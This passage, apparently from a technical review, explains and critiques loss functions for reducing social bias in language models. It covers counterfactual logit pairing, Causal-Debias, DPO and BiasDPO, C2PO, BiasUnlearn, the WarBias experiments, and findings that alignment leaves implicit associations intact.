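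### When the correction carries over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task with a method that reduces bias, then fine-tuned the result on another task. Steed and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such an intermediate step can reduce bias in later tasks. Kaneko and colleagues object that it tested only one encoder, with two datasets on gender stereotypes.

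Orgad and colleagues' experiment suggests why results might differ. A correction can carry over to another task only if it changes the encoder, because a new task needs a new classification layer. Much of the correction in their coreference system was in the encoder, while the classifier trained on balanced biographies was corrected mostly in its top layer.

Newer results are mixed. In 2026, Parihar and colleagues also compared Context-CDA with plain gender-swapping after fine-tuning on the three tasks that Kaneko and colleagues used. With BERT, Context-CDA kept its advantage on sentence similarity but was no better on biographies or inference. With GPT-2, the two methods did equally well on all three.

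Bias may carry over more readily when developers adapt a model by prompting than by fine-tuning, since prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. Unlike the fine-tuning studies, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* found that the intrinsic biases of Mistral and other generative models transfer. Later work found that prompts meant to reduce bias do not reliably prevent this. Correcting the model itself may therefore matter more for a chatbot than for a fine-tuned encoder, although a correlation between intrinsic bias and bias in the application does not prove that reducing the first would reduce the second.

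### A debiasing term in the task's own loss

If fine-tuning brings bias back, a developer can add the debiasing term to the loss used in fine-tuning. Each application must then be corrected separately, but the correction acts directly on the application's decisions. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this for toxicity detection using counterfactual logit pairing. Without the debiasing term, their classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2 per cent.

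The method swaps the identity term in each training comment x for another one, to give x′. It then penalises the difference between the classifier's outputs:

loss = Σ_x J(f(x), y) + λ Σ_x |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary classification loss and f(x) is the predicted probability. The logit g(x) is the score before it is converted to a probability, and equals log(f/(1 − f)). Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, so this pair adds 7.78λ to the loss. Using logits also magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009, but their logits differ by 2.3.

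Garg and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms in the swaps and kept 12 others for testing. They measured how much the predicted probability changed on average when they swapped identity terms in non-toxic comments, and how much the true positive rate (toxic comments caught) and true negative rate (harmless comments passed) differed between groups.

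| Training | Change after a swap, training terms | Change after a swap, new terms | True negative gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| With swapped comments added | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

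Adding swapped comments to the training data barely helped, while the penalty almost eliminated the effect of a swap for the terms used in training. Most of the effect remained for new terms, so this loss also depends on its word list. Overall performance was similar for every method, with AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964.

With λ at 1 or more, the classifier treated groups more equally in harmless comments but less equally in toxic ones. Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the answer. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. At λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. Garg and colleagues judged that the specific identity term mattered in 27 of the 83.

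Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the classifier still ignored identity terms in toxic ones. The penalty had made the identity terms' word vectors nearly identical. With λ = 5, their average cosine similarity was 0.81 (0.87 when the penalty covered all comments), compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier. If "gay" and "straight" have almost the same vector, the network can't distinguish them in any comment. A weak penalty seems better here. At λ = 0.05, it halved the effect of a swap and slightly reduced both gaps between groups.

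Garg and colleagues did not test the penalty on pre-trained transformers, so their results do not show how well it would overcome associations from pre-training. A developer could still use it when fine-tuning BERT, because it depends only on the classifier's output.

In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) combined debiasing and fine-tuning in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They first plotted sentence vectors from a BERT model debiased with Auto-Debias. Words such as "science" and "dance" were more equally distant from "man" and "woman" than in the original model, but fine-tuning on film reviews undid nearly all of this improvement.

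Their method divides the content of a sentence X into causal factors C, which determine the correct answer Y, and non-causal factors N, which should not affect it. In "The actress was brilliant", "brilliant" determines the sentiment and the actress's gender does not. The training objective is

minimise R(m_Y(m_C(X)), Y), subject to Y ⫫ N | C

One part of the model, m_C, extracts the causal factors, and the other, m_Y, predicts the answer from them. R is the ordinary task loss. The condition means that once the causal factors are known, the non-causal ones provide no further information about the answer. If most reviews of actresses in the training data are negative, ordinary fine-tuning can lower its loss by treating the word "actress" as evidence that a review is negative. The condition is meant to prevent this.

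A program can't check the condition directly, because nobody has labelled which factors are causal. Zhou and colleagues instead create several versions of the data that differ in gender or race. They take task sentences that contain group words or stereotyped words, swap the group words, and add similar sentences from other collections. The loss then favours patterns that predict the answer equally well in every version, an approach called invariant risk minimisation. Mao, Yu and colleagues use the same approach in *Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization*.

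Zhou and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, grammatical acceptability and question-answering inference. They report that it substantially reduced stereotypical associations in the fine-tuned models while maintaining task performance. Measuring after fine-tuning is better than testing only the encoder beforehand, but associations are still an intrinsic measure, so a lower score would not by itself show that a classifier makes as many mistakes about men as about women.

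A developer also has to decide for each task which factors are causal and which are non-causal, because some tasks, such as coreference resolution, need gender information.

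## What loss functions are used to debias large generative models?

A chatbot answers all kinds of requests, so its developers can't add a debiasing term for one task, as Garg and colleagues did for toxicity detection. Its bias can also be in a whole answer rather than in particular words. *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) gives the prompt "In discussing crime reduction strategies, we should" and a biased completion that proposes concentrating on mostly Black or Latino neighbourhoods. A ratio penalty that equalises the probabilities of "he" and "she" wouldn't correct this bias, because the completion contains neither word.

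To save computation, many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of full retraining. Like ADELE's adapters, LoRA leaves the original parameters frozen. It adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the parameters trained with LoRA amount to 0.08 per cent of an eight-billion-parameter model, and a run takes about three hours on one graphics card.

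Chatbot developers already train models on human comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. A debiasing method can do the same, marking the less biased answer as better.

### Direct preference optimisation

The older way to train on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers first train a second network to predict the reward. They then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted reward, while penalizing, with weight β, its divergence from a frozen copy of itself called the reference model.

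Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward network. For any reward, the model that best balances reward against divergence has a known form:

P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It starts from the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-reward answers and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

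r(x, y) = β log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for people's preferences gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ( β [ log(P(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x)) − log(P(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

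Suppose a prompt asks whether a nurse in a sentence is "he" or "she". The preferred answer is that nobody can tell, and the rejected answer is "she". The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. Before training, the model gives the same probabilities as the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.01, the ratios become 2 and 0.25. Their logarithms, 0.693 and −1.386, differ by 2.08, so with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.595.

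The loss would also be 0.595 if the preferred answer's probability fell to 0.005 and the rejected one's to 0.0025, because only the difference between their log-probabilities matters. The model would then mostly write other answers, which the loss doesn't evaluate. The reference model also constrains the new model only on the answers in the training pairs, and DPO has no separate term to preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

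Each training step raises the preferred answer's log probability and lowers the rejected one's. The step is larger for pairs the model still ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### Written pairs in BiasDPO

Allam used direct preference optimization (DPO) to reduce gender, racial and religious bias. The training dataset has over 1,100 prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased completion. Allam wrote some of these examples, with prompts likely to provoke bias, then used GPT-4 to generate more and reviewed the results.

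When every label favours the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, which encourages overfitting. Allam therefore also tried a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with a squared distance from a fixed target:

L_IPO = (D − 1/(2β))²

D is the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss. IPO with β = 0.01 worked best, although its target of D = 50 is still a very large gap.

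The main test was BBQ, the set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions that Paraschou and colleagues also used. For half of them, the correct choice is "unknown". The table gives results for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Phi-2 | Phi-2 with BiasDPO |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy overall | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| BBQ, accuracy on gender | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| BBQ, accuracy on race | 0.77 | 0.87 |
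| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), accuracy | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| BOLD (open-ended writing), toxicity on gender | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| BOLD, toxicity on race | 0.0144 | 0.0164 |
| BOLD, toxicity on religion | 0.0469 | 0.0613 |

Allam writes that the trained model beat the original on all benchmarks, but toxicity in open-ended writing rose by 14 per cent for race and 31 per cent for religion. Allam also used BBQ to choose the variant and β, so the gain on BBQ is partly due to selection.

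The two completions in a pair often differ in more than bias. For the crime prompt, the preferred completion recommends "socioeconomic factors, community support, and policing reforms". Training on this pair teaches the model to avoid a stereotype and also to favor a view about crime policy.

### Pairs of reasoning in C2PO

Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, argue that DPO cannot isolate the part of an answer that carries the bias because it compares whole answers. Each of their training pairs consists of two chains of reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model is given a question with its correct answer and writes an objective argument for that answer. It then rewrites the argument to reach a wrong answer by using a named shortcut, such as "Assume doctors are male". Some shortcuts are stereotypes, and others are habits such as favouring longer answers or judging two sentences by the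 words they share. The dataset has 15,388 pairs.

The loss scores each argument by its average log probability per token, multiplied by a constant, and takes the difference ΔS between the fair argument and the biased one:

L = λ(−log σ(ΔS)) + (1 − λ) max(0, δ − ΔS)²

The first part of the loss resembles DPO without the reference model. The second part adds a penalty until the fair argument leads by a margin δ. Feng and colleagues say that DPO stops learning once the model ranks a pair correctly, but DPO's gradient shrinks gradually. If δ = 1, the first part still has a slope of 0.27 at ΔS = 1, where the second part has none. The second part makes the gradient larger below the margin.

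On Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, C2PO reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on BBQ, compared with 50.4 for DPO. Its bias score, which adds up differences in error rates between groups, was 3.6, compared with 5.6 for DPO. This test used only questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so a model that always chose "unknown" would score 100. Many of the training pairs also came from BBQ. On WinoBias, which was not a source of training pairs, C2PO scored 49.6 per cent and every other method scored between 48 and 51.

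A second experiment gives independent evidence on BiasDPO, with a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Training | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias score | StereoSet accuracy | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 4.8 | 60.1 | 60.5 |
| BiasDPO | 57.6 | 9.1 | 47.1 | 71.3 |
| BiasDPO with C2PO | 65.5 | 6.5 | 46.7 | 76.2 |

Feng and colleagues found that training with BiasDPO left the model more biased than the untreated one, even with C2PO added, although they emphasise that adding C2PO improved on BiasDPO. The six other versions they trained with different preference losses were also more biased than the untreated model, although all of them answered more questions correctly. General ability did not decline much, at least in mathematics.

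### Mixed results for DPO

Other experiments with DPO had better results. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) describes training three chat models on GenderAlign, a set of 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. The training reduced bias on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, even when a search system supplied the models with stereotyped documents. It reduced bias less when the text contained the answer.

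*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* used a stricter task, in which the model had to describe people in 15 occupations with at least one word for ambition or drive and at least one for warmth or care. The DPO training used 750 pairs, in which the preferred description contained both kinds of word. The paper concludes in its subtitle that "Preference Learning Fails, Supervision Succeeds". DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the balanced description relative to the unbalanced one, but does not require it to produce both kinds of word.

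A model can also score better by learning the format of a test. Paraschou and colleagues turned 3,847 BBQ questions about gender into 7,694 DPO pairs. Training on these pairs raised Mistral's accuracy by 14.5 points across all attributes. However, the share of its answers in the required format also rose, by 5 to 11 points for most attributes, so some of the gain came from following instructions better.

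### Unlearning stereotyped text

DPO needs a better answer paired with each biased one. Unlearning instead lowers the probability of text the model should stop producing. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on that text. Because this loss, −log P, has no upper limit, the updates never weaken, and the model can eventually collapse.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, use a gentler loss called negative preference optimisation. For a stereotyped sentence y, it is

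L_forget = (2/β) log(1 + (P(y) / P_ref(y))^β)

This is DPO's loss without the preferred answer, apart from a constant factor. With β = 0.1, its slope with respect to log P(y) starts at 1, the same as for gradient ascent. The slope falls to 0.77 when the sentence is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.09 when the sentence's log probability has dropped by 30.

Their method, BiasUnlearn, combines three terms:

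L = α₁ L_forget + α₂ L_retain + α₃ KL(P ‖ P_ref)

L_retain is the ordinary next-word loss on anti-stereotypical sentences. The Kullback–Leibler term compares the model with the reference on sentences unrelated to the stereotype, which keeps the model's other predictions close to the reference's.

The first two terms push the model away from the stereotype and keep pushing past equality. Liu and colleagues therefore add some anti-stereotypical sentences to the text the model must forget, which slows the shift toward anti-stereotypes. When the stereotype score (SS) for a type of bias falls below 50 during training, they also swap the two sets, so that training pushes the other way. *MASCRDM* (2026), which reruns the method on Qwen3-8B, also describes a stopping rule that is meant to end training when the SS for every type of bias is within two points of 50.

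In Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, SS fell from 67.7 to 51.7, while the language modelling score (LMS) fell by only 0.4 points. BiasEdit, which equalises the two probabilities directly, lowered the same model's LMS by 26 points. Liu and colleagues trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another, the development set. They also write that results on "the development set" trigger the swaps. If these are the same sentences, the test data determined when the method made swaps. CrowS-Pairs is a better check, and Llama 3's score there fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion.

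They also removed parts of the method in turn and trained the large version of GPT-2 for 1,000 steps:

| Training | SS | LMS |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.7 | 93.0 |
| Without the retain term | 47.6 | 57.7 |
| Without the divergence penalty | 43.1 | 88.2 |
| Without anti-stereotypes in the forget set | 44.7 | 86.8 |

Without the retain term, the model lost most of its ability to tell sense from nonsense. The other two parts mattered more for keeping the bias from reversing.

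BiasUnlearn barely changed chat models' performance on other tasks. Llama 3's conversation rating fell from 7.83 to 7.68 on a ten-point scale, and its sentiment and grammar scores changed by at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues then added the weight changes learned on the base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral to the chat versions. This lowered SS from 66.0 to 50.8 in Llama 3 and from 65.2 to 53.6 in Mistral. They infer that the bias becomes fixed in pre-training and survives later training.

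They also ran DPO on the same data. SS kept falling during training, so DPO could reach 50 but would then reverse the bias unless training stopped in time.

### Stereotypes the model has not seen in training

In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) tested whether unlearning some stereotypes weakens others about the same group. They collected 120 stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people (who have fled their homes but not their country) and had a language model write 1,007 sets of three sentences in Ukrainian. One set contains "Veterans do not respect the law", a reply that their respect for the law "should be judged by their actions", and a sentence about veterans looking at photographs of waterfalls. The English version is a machine translation.

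The replies are usually longer than the stereotypes, which lowers their probability. Makovska and colleagues therefore compare each sentence with a copy that replaces the group with "people":

score = log P(sentence) − log P(copy)

SS is the percentage of sets in which the stereotype scores higher than the reply.

The researchers tested BiasUnlearn and a weighted form of gradient ascent, both with a divergence penalty on unrelated sentences. They trained 48 LoRA adapters, one for each combination of six models (8 to 27 billion parameters), two groups, two languages and the two methods. They kept related claims together when splitting the data, so no test stereotype had a paraphrase in the training set.

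SS on the unseen stereotypes fell in 46 of the 48 adapters, and significantly in 35. The training signal clearly carries over to new claims. But a fall is an improvement only if it ends closer to 50, as these Ukrainian results show:

| Model | Group | Before | BiasUnlearn | Gradient ascent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | veterans | 77.5 | 26.6 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | displaced people | 75.9 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
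| MamayLM (27 billion) | displaced people | 54.3 | 16.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | displaced people | 41.1 | 27.3 | 39.9 |

The largest fall, 50.9 points in the first row, left the model almost as far from 50 as before. MamayLM moved from near balance to far from it, and Llama 3.1 already favoured the replies at the start. Only 13 of the 48 adapters finished closer to 50 than they started, 4 with BiasUnlearn and 9 with gradient ascent. Makovska and colleagues acknowledge the overshoot and leave it for future work. The overshoot may do less harm here than on StereoSet, since many of the replies only ask that people be judged individually.

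The adapters had much less effect on decisions. Makovska and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions, such as which of two tenants damaged the furniture. When the text did not reveal the answer and the model had to choose a person, every adapter changed the share of stereotypical choices by less than six points. For Gemma 3 and veterans, where SS had fallen by 50.9 points, that share rose from 40.9 to 45.1 per cent.

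Accuracy on questions whose text contained the answer stayed the same in 47 of the 48 adapters and fell by one point in the other. This shows that the models could still read a short passage, but the questions did not test their knowledge, reasoning or writing on other subjects.

### Losses with and without a neutral point

The overshoot occurs because DPO and unlearning losses only push a model in one direction, whereas most earlier penalties are smallest when the model treats two groups alike.

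| Loss | What it measures | Where it is smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Bollegala's penalty | hidden states of single words | stereotyped words at right angles to gendered ones |
| Lyu and colleagues' triplet loss | vectors of whole sentences | a stereotype close to its less stereotypical version and far from another stereotype |
| Ratio penalty | probabilities of single words | both group words equally likely |
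| DPO | probabilities of whole answers | the preferred answer as far ahead as possible |
| BiasUnlearn's forget term | probabilities of stereotyped sentences | the stereotype has no probability |

Only the first two losses in the table penalise an internal association. Lyu and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-2 and Llama 2, so this approach can be applied to generative models. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also acts on internal representations, using a direction from stereotypes to anti-stereotypes. With one version of the method, a model chose stereotypes on StereoSet less often (47.7 per cent, down from 52.7) and anti-stereotypes more often (40.2 per cent, up from 35.8). Another version lowered stereotypes further, to 45.6 per cent, but the model mostly chose unrelated options instead, which rose from 11.5 to 16.8 per cent.

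A loss on answers changes the network's parameters, and the weight changes that Liu and colleagues transferred between models suggest that it can affect something general. But the loss does not measure what changes inside the model. A model can lower DPO's loss by weakening the stereotype or by learning to recognise questions about bias and answer them carefully.

### Biased associations after alignment

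*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences, mostly teaches the model to state unbiased answers, while the biased associations remain and influence its decisions. The paper compares this to people who sincerely reject prejudice but still show it in association tests.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 explicit and implicit prompts. Explicit prompts ask how strongly the model agrees, for example, that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts ask it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and should pair "black" with the negative word in half of the implicit tasks.

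| Version of Llama 3 | Explicit bias (%) | Implicit bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6 | 64.1 |
| Aligned | 8.1 | 91.4 |

Alignment nearly eliminated the stated bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. To find the cause, Sun and colleagues copied the eight-billion-parameter version's hidden states for "black" and "white" into a prompt for identifying whether a word refers to race or colour. The aligned model's states favoured the colour meaning, while the base model's fitted both meanings about equally. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model does not represent the task as concerning race, so the caution it learned is not triggered.

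Their results may also show less racial bias than they appear to. If the model takes "black" as a colour, it may link the word to a revolver or a negative word partly because of the colour of guns and phrases such as "black mood". When the prompts used names that made race clear, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave the biased answer in only 38.5 per cent of cases, below the neutral 50 per cent. The comparison also covers all of Llama 3's alignment training, which had many aims besides fairness, so it does not isolate the effect of a debiasing loss.

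Sun and colleagues also replaced the smaller aligned model's hidden states for the two words with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". This made race easier for the model to recognise, which is the opposite of what adversarial training and linear erasure aim for. Implicit bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, and the change worked best in the early layers.
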